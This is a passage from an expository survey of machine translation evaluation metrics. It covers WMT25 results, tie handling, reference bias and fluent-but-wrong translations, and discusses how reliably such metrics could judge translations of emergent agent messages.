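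Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which the metric and people agree on the better system, is harder to inflate in this way. In the example it is 6 out of 10 with E and 2 out of 6 without. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) applied it to human judgments of 4,380 systems. COMET agreed with people on about 83 percent of pairs and BLEU on about 75 percent, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the worse system about one time in four.

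### The 2025 results

In WMT's most recent published comparison, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (November 2025), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues tested 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. They chose source texts that were hard to translate, many of them a paragraph long. Human raters used error span annotation for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two.

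For whole systems, agreement was measured with soft pairwise accuracy, a refinement of pairwise accuracy. The plain version marks the metric right or wrong on each pair of systems, even when the two are practically equal. The soft version calculates how statistically certain the difference between the two systems is, once from the human ratings and once from the metric's scores. The metric gets more credit the closer these two certainties are, and guessing earns about 0.5.

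The score for single outputs uses only pairs of translations of the same source. It is the share of those pairs for which the metric and people agree, either on which translation is better or that the two are tied. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. Both columns are forms of accuracy, although the results tables label them as correlations.

| Rater | What it reads | System level | Segment level |
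|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | source, translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | reference, translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | reference, translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | reference, translation | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | reference, translation | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | source, reference, translation | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
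| Sentinel-src | source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

YiSi-1 compares word vectors, much like BERTScore, and chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words. The two sentinels are controls that lack information a real metric needs. Sentinel-src scores a translation without taking it as input.

The large language models were best at ranking systems, but simple reference-based metrics did better on single outputs. There, GPT-4.1 scored slightly below Sentinel-cand, a control that uses neither the source nor a reference and so cannot check whether a translation preserves the meaning. The best segment-level score, 0.558, is only about 0.06 higher than Sentinel-cand's.

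Lavie and colleagues were surprised that the older metrics did so well, since trained metrics had done better in recent years. They suggest that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may be responsible, but they don't claim to have explained it. Part of COMET's weak result comes from translation systems that had probably been tuned to score well on metrics like it. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at system level, while BLEU and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

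References seem to help language models too. TASER, which prompts an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 0.499 on single outputs without references and 0.549 with them. Its system-level score with references was 0.846, close to the top. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Ties

Some of the language models' poor segment-level results may come from how they assign scores. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so it treats every pair as a tie. It is right only when people also scored the two translations equally, so its accuracy implies that about 19 percent of the pairs were human ties. A rater that always picked a winner by tossing a coin would be right on half of the other 81 percent, for an overall accuracy of about 0.40.

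Claude 4 scored 0.352, lower than a coin flip would, yet it ranked whole systems very well. It is more likely that it gave many translations exactly the same score, perhaps a round number, and lost credit whenever people saw a difference, than that it is so bad at telling good translations from poor ones. Averaging over many segments would hide these ties at system level.

The treatment of ties has changed over the years. The version of Kendall's τ that Rei and colleagues used gives no credit for a tie, although two flawless translations should get equal scores. The newer measure, which researchers write as acc_eq, gives credit for correctly predicted ties:

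acc_eq = (pairs in the right order + ties that both people and the metric give) ÷ all pairs

Metrics such as COMET output long decimals and almost never produce an exact tie, so this measure would put them at a disadvantage. To compensate, tie calibration counts two scores as tied if they are within a threshold of each other, and uses the threshold that gives the metric its best result. It cannot separate identical scores.

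Calibration can also hide a complete lack of information. On English-to-Maasai translation, every rater, including Sentinel-src, scored 0.673 against a second set of human ratings. People had evidently rated about two thirds of the pairs as ties, probably because so many translations were equally bad. No metric could do better than treating every pair as a tie.

### The choice of statistic changes the ranking

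Counting pairs also penalizes a metric as much for reversing two translations that differ by one minor error as for preferring nonsense to a good translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) tries to correct this weakness.

Pearson's correlation takes the size of differences into account, but both common ways of applying it to single outputs have problems. The first is to compute it separately for each source segment and average the results. Each segment then has fewer than 30 scores, and if all the translations are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that one looks like an extreme outlier. The second is to compute it once over all translations of all segments. This rewards a metric for giving lower scores to translations of difficult sources, even if it cannot tell two translations of the same source apart.

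Dilanni and Deutsch's alternative is pairwise difference Pearson, or PDP. For each pair of translations of the same source, it takes the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric scores. If people give two translations −1 and −6, and a metric gives them 0.8 and 0.5, the pair contributes the points (5, 0.3) and (−5, −0.3). Including both means the order of the two translations doesn't matter. PDP then computes a single Pearson correlation over the points from all segments.

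The choice among these four statistics has a large effect on how metrics rank. Here are the ranks of some of the 26 metrics that Dilanni and Deutsch compared on 2024 English-to-German data.

| Metric | Pearson per segment | Pearson over all | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-QE | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| BLEURT-20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| BLEU | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Sentinel-cand | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
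| Sentinel-src | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

XCOMET-QE, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, ranks second by one statistic and eighth by another. Sentinel-src ranks 13th when Pearson correlation is computed over all translations at once, although it does not take the translations as input. Sentinel-cand ranks sixth under acc_eq, ahead of 20 other metrics, but 16th under PDP.

To see why, Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly, and checked which ones the two statistics rated highly. Metrics that detected frequent errors tended to do well under acc_eq, while those that detected errors people considered serious tended to do well under PDP. Sentinel-cand probably catches many small lapses in fluency, which would help it more under acc_eq than under PDP.

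They also treated a second and third round of human ratings as if they were metrics. For English to German in 2023, these ranked first and second under PDP, but only fifth and eighth under acc_eq. Several automatic metrics are unlikely to predict human judgment better than other humans do, so this is a good argument for PDP. However, a single extreme score can distort PDP considerably, and the tests cover only four language pairs.

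The severity of an error matters a lot in agent messages. Translating "giraffe" as "zebra" is worse than using an awkward preposition, so someone choosing a metric to catch serious errors should not rely on a statistic that counts both the same.

### Languages where metrics fail

Averages over 14 language pairs hide some severe failures. Many systems that should have translated into Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic instead. In system-level agreement with the second set of human ratings, BERTScore and BLEU both scored 0.87 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.85, but COMETKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, scored 0.10. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so COMETKiwi ranked the systems almost in reverse, probably because it gave high scores to good Modern Standard Arabic.

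Lavie and colleagues also tested whether raters could find disastrous translations, defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100. This test is closer than a ranking to what someone reading a single translation needs. They scored each rater by F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were disastrous with the share of disastrous translations that were flagged, and treated the second human annotator as another rater.

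| Target language | Second human | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Sentinel-src |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 73% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 61% | 18% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 16% | 13% |

In Arabic, disasters were so common that a rater could score 76 percent by calling every translation a disaster, which makes GPT-4.1's 84 percent less impressive than it looks. In Estonian and Russian, the second human annotator also scored badly. The two annotators evidently disagreed about which translations were disasters, so there was little consistent human judgment for a metric to match.

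Metrics also do poorly on languages with little text to learn from. Lavie and colleagues report a test on African languages in which most metrics had a rank correlation below 0.4 with human ratings of adequacy. For Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation fell to about 0.1.

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages. The highest segment-level correlation with adequacy was 0.311, for a language model, and it fell to 0.282 without outliers. The two human annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.54 to 0.78, depending on the language, but these figures exclude the translations on which the annotators disagreed most. Nearly all the metrics correlated better with fluency than with adequacy.

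Esperanto is an interesting case because it was designed, though unlike an emergent protocol it has a large Wikipedia and a community of speakers. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) compared metric scores with human preferences for translations from Spanish into Esperanto. The average τ was 0.06 for BLEU, 0.12 for chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words), 0.19 for COMET and 0.33 for MetricX. The paper used chrF++ as its main metric, partly because of the WMT25 results, so a metric that does well on one set of languages won't necessarily do best on another. The trained metrics, COMET and MetricX, agreed better with human preferences here, even though neither was trained on ratings of Esperanto.

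Most of these failures involve an unfamiliar target language. Translations of agent messages are in English, which every metric handles well, so reference-based metrics should avoid that problem. Metrics that rely on the source text may still be unreliable, because an agent protocol is even more unfamiliar than Emakhuwa.

### Why a noisy metric can still rank systems

A metric can be poor on single outputs and good on whole systems because averaging removes random error. Suppose translator A is truly better than translator B by 0.2 points per message. For any one message, the metric reports this difference plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The metric picks A when the error doesn't outweigh the 0.2, and the chance of that is

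P(A wins on one message) = Φ(0.2 ÷ 1) = 0.58

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. This is only a little better than a coin toss. If the errors are independent, the average error over n messages has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the chance becomes Φ(0.2 × √n).

| Messages | Chance that the metric picks A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |
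| 400 | 99.997% |

The metric itself does not improve from the first row to the last. It would be 95 percent reliable on a single message only if the true difference were about 1.64 points, eight times the difference in the example.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the errors on any two messages have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

and the first term stays the same however large n becomes. With ρ at just 0.05, the chance of picking A from 400 messages drops to 81 percent, and a million messages would barely raise it. Errors that all the references share are of this kind, so averaging does not remove them.

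Agents reuse their messages, which is another reason to doubt independence. If 400 test photographs produce only 40 distinct messages, the translator may have produced only 40 different translations, and a mistake in one will recur whenever its message does. In the extreme case where the metric's error is the same each time a message recurs, the chance of picking A is Φ(0.2 × √40), or about 90 percent.

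In the WMT25 data, a difference in BLEU can be statistically significant even when people don't see a significant difference. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems gives 80 percent confidence that the gap is not due to chance. A gap of 3.0 points is needed for 80 percent confidence that people also see a significant difference. Among the four protocols of Levy and colleagues, only the highest and lowest BLEU scores differ by that much. The threshold comes from ordinary translation, so it is at best a rough guide for agents.

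### When there are only three systems

Averaging over more messages makes each system's score more precise, but the number of systems still limits what a system-level correlation can show about a metric.

Without ties, Kendall's τ is the number of pairs a metric orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. Three systems form only three pairs, so τ can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. There are six ways to rank three systems, so a metric that ranks them at random has a one in six chance of scoring a perfect 1. Pearson's correlation is hardly more informative with so few systems, since it would have to exceed 0.99 to pass the usual significance test.

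In the Indian-languages study, Kulkarni and colleagues used three translation systems. The only system-level values they report for individual metrics on translation are 1, 0.33 and −0.33. Of the 29 metrics, 27 scored a perfect 1, which they take as a sign that metrics rank systems reliably.

So many perfect scores are unlikely to be luck, but they may only mean that the three systems were easy to tell apart. MoverScore and BARTScore, two metrics based on pretrained language models, both scored 1 at system level, but their segment-level correlations with adequacy were 0.059 and 0.058. A perfect system-level score is therefore weak evidence that a metric is good.

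Studies of agents have the same limitation. Andreas and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a phrase, one of them random. Even if they had collected human ratings of adequacy and a metric had ranked the three correctly, that might only have shown that the metric gives random phrases lower scores. Yao and colleagues had 200 snapshots, which is plenty for a correlation, but the one they computed was not with human ratings.

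Even with many translators and a long test set, a researcher would learn only which translator to use. Someone monitoring agents may have one message, "s35 s40 s40 s40 s40 s40 s32", and one translation about a tennis player, and need to know whether to believe that translation. They have no second translation to compare it with and nothing to average over. A metric that ranks translators correctly 85 percent of the time may be little better than chance on this message.

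## How much does the reference decide the score?

A translation is usually scored against a single reference, so its score depends partly on who wrote that reference. Reference bias is the tendency to score candidates higher when they resemble the reference. Researchers disagree about whether it affects people who rate translations with a reference in front of them. They agree that it affects automatic metrics, but how much harm it does there is an open question.

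### Do references sway human raters?

Many raters cannot read the source language. They see a reference and a candidate translation, and judge how much of the reference's meaning the candidate expresses. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested whether such raters' scores depend on which reference they see. The study used machine translations of 100 Chinese news sentences, each with references from four teams of professional translators. Twenty English speakers each rated all 100 translations from 1 to 5. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different team's references. Another five people, who could read Chinese, rated the same translations against the source.

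If references sway raters, two people with the same reference should agree more than two people with different ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references and 0.190 for pairs with the source. The average rating also varied by group, from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters.

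In their example, the candidate translation is "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it 3.4 on average when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, not everything is up to you to decide". Fomicheva and Specia treat the two references as carrying the same message, but "not everything" is a weaker claim than "all this", so the lower rating may be a fair judgment of meaning.

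*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same ratings and found that the margins of error around the kappas were too narrow. With a standard calculation, the margins for 0.197 and 0.163 overlap. Raters within one group, who all saw the same references, had averages up to 0.97 points apart. The largest gap between groups was only 0.76, so it may come from some raters being stricter than others.

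They then ran their own test. Professional translators corrected the errors in machine translations, working from the source without a reference. Crowd workers rated each machine translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its own corrected version. A correct translation with unusual wording needs little correction, so it should score well against the corrected version. If wording sways raters, the same translation should score unfairly low against the ordinary reference.

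The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885 on the 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 on 70 English-to-Spanish translations. BLEU scores against the ordinary references correlated much more weakly with the ratings against corrected versions, at 0.399 for Chinese and 0.588 for Spanish.

One translation in each language pair stood out because it was rated well against its corrected version but poorly against the ordinary reference. In the Chinese case, the reference was wrong. In the Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man", which the machine translated as "un hombre sencillo" (roughly, an uncomplicated man) and the human translator as "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues accept both as correct, although they differ in meaning.

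The choice of sentences can't explain why the two studies disagree, since they share the 100 Chinese ones. The number of ratings probably matters more. Ma and colleagues averaged at least 15 per translation, so differences in strictness largely cancelled out, while Fomicheva and Specia compared individual raters, who already agreed little. The tests also detect different effects, because a reference that makes raters mark everything down lowers a group's average but doesn't change a correlation if every score shifts equally. A correlation of 0.885 also doesn't rule out some bias on particular sentences.

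On balance, the claim of strong bias looks unsupported, though a small bias remains possible. People seem to allow for differences in wording fairly well, but they can't correct for a reference with the wrong meaning if the reference is all they have.

### References that sound translated

BLEU is designed to favour candidates that resemble the reference. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) examines how this also rewards matching the reference's style. Human translators tend to follow the source's word order and choice of words, which produces a style called translationese. A machine translation in that style will match more of the reference's n-grams than one in more natural prose, even if both are correct.

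Linguists paraphrased existing references. They changed very little in a trial on 100 sentences, so the final instructions told them to change as much as possible without changing the meaning. In one headline, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. A paraphrase of its German translation means roughly that the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells.

Freitag and colleagues then used each set of references to compute BLEU for 22 English-to-German systems from WMT 2019. They used Kendall's τ to compare each resulting ranking with the human ranking. They also had people rate the adequacy of the references.

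| Reference set | Adequacy of the references (0–100) | τ between BLEU and human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second professional translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| All four at once | not applicable | 0.75 |

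The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU ordered about eight more pairs correctly. The gain is modest, but it came from changing the references alone. BLEU improved with the paraphrases even though raters scored them lower for adequacy than the translations they came from. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters found freely worded sentences harder to check against the source.

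Giving BLEU all four references at once did not help. The two ordinary translations probably share a style and therefore a bias. The paraphrases add few new matches, so they hardly change the score.

### Better references, and more of them

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, studied single segments instead of whole systems, using four human translations of the same English news text into Czech that differed in quality and cost. The table gives the segment-level τ between metric scores and human ratings. The last column averages six metrics, including BLEU and two versions of COMET.

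| Who wrote the reference | BLEU | COMET (2020) | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agency, lowest quality | 0.082 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| Commercial agency, better quality | 0.103 | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.181 | 0.147 |

The scholars' translations were the best by human standards and the most expensive, but the high-quality agency's translations made better references. The scholars had often rearranged sentences to get a natural Czech word order, so machine translations that stayed closer to the English matched them less well.

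More references helped too. Scoring each candidate against all four translations and averaging the results raised the six-metric average to 0.166. When Zouhar and Bojar drew from a larger pool that included edited versions of these translations, most of the gain came from the first seven references.

These results seem to contradict those of Freitag and colleagues, where free rewording helped and extra references did not. The difference between scoring single segments and scoring whole systems may explain this. A freely worded reference matches any one candidate in few places, which makes the score for a single segment noisier. Over 2,000 sentences this noise largely averages out, but a shared bias towards translationese remains. Extra references mostly reduce noise, so they should help most with single segments. The studies also differ in language and metrics, so this is only a likely explanation.

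Levy and colleagues used five captions per photograph as references for agent messages, which may make the score of a single translation more stable in the same way. But the captioners didn't see the message, and adding a sixth caption written the same way wouldn't fix that.

### References that contain errors

The references discussed so far were at least good translations, but *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) argues that this can no longer be assumed. WMT's MQM annotators mark errors in the human reference as if it were another system's output. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it ranked 2nd of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and 8th of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German ranked 6th and 9th of 19.

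Annotators marked at least one error in between 19 and 87 percent of reference segments, depending on the language pair. Kim and colleagues caution that this range reflects differences between annotators as much as differences in quality. Many of the errors are also minor matters of style.

One study tested how errors in references affect metrics. It took 705 edited human translations from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean, damaged them in seven ways, and scored the same candidate against the clean and the damaged reference. The table gives the share of segments where the candidate scored higher against the damaged reference, averaged over the three languages.

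| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or missing letters | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated pieces of the source | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language instead | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Negation added or removed | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
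| Different names | 98% | 95% | 27% | 23% |

XCOMET and MetricX, which also use the source, handled swapped names correctly in about three quarters of cases, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name is too strong for these two. On references with few names to swap, however, their rates fell to 38 and 30 percent respectively. This is worrying because 87 percent of the real references with a marked name error had exactly one such error.

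The figures for chrF and BERTScore look doubtful. When names in the reference were replaced, chrF rose by 43 points on average, and replacing a name can hardly do that by itself. One printed example suggests that rewording contributed. In both the source and the clean German reference, a device runs for about four hours on a full charge. The damaged reference rewords the whole sentence and inserts the name "Weber", although neither the source nor the clean reference contains a name. If many of the damaged references were new sentences that happened to be closer to the candidates, much of the increase would come from the rewording.

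Wrong names also changed how metrics ranked nine translation systems. Of the 36 pairs of systems, between six and eight switched order under chrF, depending on the language, and between one and three under XCOMET and MetricX. Five of the other six kinds of damage switched at most two pairs under any metric. The sixth, a reference in a third language, switched three or four pairs under the trained metrics.

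Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect with naturally occurring errors. They took 288 segments of a human English-to-German translation with no marked errors and scored them against another human translation. The average chrF score was 52.2 where this reference had errors and 59.9 where it had none. However, COMETKiwi, which doesn't use references, also gave lower scores to the segments with faulty references (0.895 compared with 0.963), so those segments may have been harder to translate.

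### Replacing the source or the reference

Hybrid metrics such as COMET take both the source and a reference, so in principle they could use the source to correct for a bad reference. Gain and colleagues tested how much they do. They first scored a translation known to be good, using its own source and reference. Next they replaced the source with one from another example in the same language pair, which made the translation wrong, and scored it again. Finally they restored the original source, which made the translation correct again, and replaced the reference with one for a different sentence.

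For German to English, COMET's score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. If a metric's adequacy score depended mainly on the source, the wrong source should lower it more than the wrong reference. The table gives averages for all 6,902 examples across 14 translation directions.

| Metric | Everything correct | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Examples where the reference mattered more |
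|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 99.54% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 96.18% |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 74.91% |

COMET's score fell in 98 percent of examples when the source was wrong, but only by about 0.04 on average, a tenth of the effect of a wrong reference. XCOMET, which was also trained to find individual errors, reacts to the source much more strongly.

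The average for MetricX combines different results for the two translation directions. The reference mattered more than the source in 96 percent of examples translated into English, but in only 47 percent of those translated out of English. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely on whichever of the two texts is in English, but their data can't confirm this because every language pair they tested included English.

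In the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, a metric does well if its score drops when the reference gets worse. Gain and colleagues treat such a drop as a fault, since the translation is as good as before. Their reading is better for judging adequacy, because a metric that checked a translation against its source would give the same score whatever happened to the reference. The third-language results also look better on this reading. A Spanish reference for a German translation has the right meaning in the wrong language, so there is little reason for a multilingual metric to lower the score.

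The replacement test exaggerates the danger in everyday use. Real references are rarely about something else entirely, and a metric trained on mostly sound references had few examples from which to learn to discount a bad one. The test shows which text the score depends on, but not how often that dependence leads to a wrong score.

### Why references still help

Gain and colleagues would keep references only as supporting evidence, but several results suggest they deserve more weight. At WMT25, references improved the scores of a language-model judge on single outputs. In the Czech study by Zouhar and Bojar, the 2020 version of COMET had a τ of 0.171 without a reference and between 0.172 and 0.185 with one. That improvement is small, and with the worst reference it is only 0.001.

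Gain and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) that appears to weaken their case. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a system-level accuracy of 0.891 when given the reference and the translation, but 0.876 when given the source as well. Gain and colleagues reply that the model was better at comparing texts within one language than across languages, and that this doesn't make the source unnecessary.

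Both sides can be right as long as most references are sound. Suppose a metric that follows the reference picks the better of two translations 90 percent of the time when the reference is sound, and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading. A metric that uses only the source is right 75 percent of the time. If p is the share of sound references, the two are equally accurate when

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.75

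which gives p = 0.75. With invented numbers like these, references improve average accuracy whenever more than three quarters of them are sound, although the metric fails badly on the rest. High agreement with human ratings is therefore compatible with the fault that Gain and colleagues found. Their argument has most force for someone who needs to trust one translation and doesn't know whether its reference is sound.

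A sound reference is useful because its writer understood the source. It expresses the source's meaning in a language the metric handles well, so comparing the candidate with the reference indirectly compares the candidate with the source.

### When the metric cannot read the source

When a hybrid metric scores a translation of an agent message, only the reference gives it useful information. Giving COMET "s35 s40 s40 s40 s40 s40 s32" as its source is close to the wrong-source condition, in which it still gave good translations an average of 0.840. A candidate that agrees with the photograph's caption would probably score well whatever the message means. XCOMET and MetricX might lower every candidate's score, as they did with wrong sources, but that penalty wouldn't depend on the message's meaning, so it wouldn't separate right translations from wrong ones. In effect, all three metrics would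 compare the candidate with the caption. MetricX wouldn't avoid this problem, because these translations are into English, where it relied on the reference most.

In the example above, a source-only metric that cannot interpret the protocol would be right half the time, by chance. A metric that relies on the reference would do better if more than a third of the references were sound, because 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5 gives p = 1/3. So even a set of mostly unsound references could be better than none. Below one third, though, the metric would do worse than chance, and nobody knows what share of captions correctly state what the messages mean.

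The usual safeguards don't help either. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a reference-free score next to the reference-based one to show where they disagree, but the reference-free score is uninformative for agent messages. There is also no equivalent for agent messages of Fomicheva and Specia's bilingual raters or the translators who corrected the output for Ma and colleagues.

Part of the replacement test still works without such people. A researcher could keep the candidate and the caption, substitute another message, and see whether the score changes. An unchanged score would mean the metric is not using the message, but a changed score may reflect only a different string of letters and digits.

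## Can a fluent translation hide a wrong meaning?

A translation can drop a clause, swap two names or reverse who did what to whom, and still be perfect English. Gain and colleagues point out that such errors may be impossible to find from the translation alone.

### Why evaluators gave up two scales

In 2006 and 2007, WMT raters scored adequacy and fluency separately. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) recounts that agreement between raters was so poor that the organisers dropped the scales. From 2008 to 2016, the official results came from rankings instead. Each rater saw a reference and ranked five translations of the same sentence. A ranking shows which translation a person prefers, but not whether they prefer it for its meaning or its grammar.

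Researchers returned to scoring with direct assessment after finding that its 100-point scale, adjusted for each rater's strictness, gave more consistent results. WMT tried this in 2016 and made it official in 2017, but only for adequacy. Earlier studies had found that adequacy and fluency scores were highly correlated, so one scale seemed enough. By 2022, the main WMT translation task used a single score for overall quality. MQM's error categories separate adequacy from fluency again.

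Martindale and Carpuat instead suspect that the correlation arises because fluency has an outsized effect on raters, so that an "adequacy" score measures general quality. Part of the correlation is probably real, though, because badly broken text also loses its meaning. In their study, about half of the readers who had understood every other translation misunderstood a garbled one.

Accuracy and fluency scores are also far from interchangeable. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.392 between them across the WMT translations. It calculates both scores from MQM error marks, with 25 as the perfect score. More than half of the translations had a perfect score on each scale, which makes the relationship hard to measure precisely.

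Fluent translations with the wrong meaning are rare in ordinary machine translation. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 among 43,911 translations from WMT 2016, or about 1 percent. They can still do harm, as in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

### What readers trust

Martindale and Carpuat tested how such errors affect trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages, supposedly from one system. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system. They then saw a human translation and could revise both ratings.

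Everyone saw the same translated passages except for the fourth. One group got another good translation, one got a fluent translation with the wrong meaning, and one got a garbled translation that kept more of the meaning. All three were real system outputs for the same source passage.

After the garbled translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered as soon as participants saw another good translation. After the misleading one, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Participants' trust in the misleading translation was 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards, so learning the right meaning did not measurably change it.

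The experiment used only one misleading passage, and nobody checked whether participants noticed that the human translation contradicted it. Participants also had nothing to lose by being misled. At the start, 57 percent of the misleading group already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31 percent of the group that saw the garbled passage. The result is therefore better evidence that readers overlook errors of meaning than that they don't mind them. Overlooking them is still a problem for someone reading translated agent messages, who won't be shown a correct version afterwards.

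### Hallucinations and smaller errors

Neural translation systems write more fluently than the systems they replaced. Martindale and Carpuat cite a 2017 study by Koehn and Knowles, which found that neural systems can also produce fluent text unrelated to the source, especially when training data is scarce or covers a different subject. Content with no basis in the source is called hallucination. Levy and colleagues built a translator for agent messages with no translated examples at all, which is an extreme case of scarce data. The "and a mouse" that it added to one translation may be a small hallucination.

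Comparison with a sound reference will usually reveal when a whole sentence is unrelated to its source, but smaller errors are harder for metrics to detect. ACES, a collection of challenge sets by Moghe and colleagues, tests whether metrics can detect them. Each item pairs a correct translation with one that contains a specific error, and the metric should score the correct one higher. According to Gain and colleagues, the 2025 version covers 68 kinds of accuracy error in 146 language pairs, and Moghe and colleagues used it to test 47 metrics.

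In some items the reference is ambiguous, so only the source shows which translation is right. Reference-based metrics often failed to use the source, and surface similarity to the reference could distort their scores. Moghe and colleagues concluded that metrics should rely more on the source, but that would not help when no metric can interpret the source.

Some errors show up only when a sentence is read with the ones around it. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) alters translations in ways that mostly leave each sentence acceptable but spoil the document. In one example, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schroeder meet in Berlin, and the next sentence of the French translation is correct by itself but refers to the three men as "elles", the feminine form of "they".

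Dahan and colleagues tested eight metrics on passages of different lengths and found that none really captured whether a document was coherent. A reference translation could even make coherence errors harder to detect. The evidence on pronouns is thin, with no more than ten documents for either singular or plural pronouns in any language. There were 55 to 110 documents per language for the other wording changes, such as inconsistent verb tenses. A translated exchange between agents could likewise be wrong as a whole even though every message is plausible.

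### When accuracy and fluency pull apart

Lim and colleagues argue that accuracy and fluency tend to rise together only across translations of different sentences. Among translations of the same sentence, the more accurate ones tend to be less fluent, so a fluent translation may still have the wrong meaning.

The example is "I issued you a refund of the book", translated into German. The most fluent version uses the ordinary verb for "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The most accurate version uses the right verb, but in a tense found mostly in formal writing. The first three rows of the table give the real scores. The other three give invented scores for a harder sentence, each ten points lower.

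| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Refund | 2 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Refund | 3 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Harder sentence | 1 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Harder sentence | 2 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Harder sentence | 3 | 15.0 | 13.0 |

Within each sentence, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is −0.85. Across all six translations it is 0.95, because the harder sentence lowers both scores. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

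Lim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect it. Let x be the source and y a translation. They use p(x | y), the probability of the source given the translation, as a measure of accuracy, and p(y), the probability of the translation as a piece of text, as a measure of fluency. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | y) + log p(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

For a given source, p(x) is fixed. If a translator considers only good translations, p(y | x) is also roughly the same for all of them. The two terms on the left then have a nearly constant sum, so when one goes up, the other must go down.

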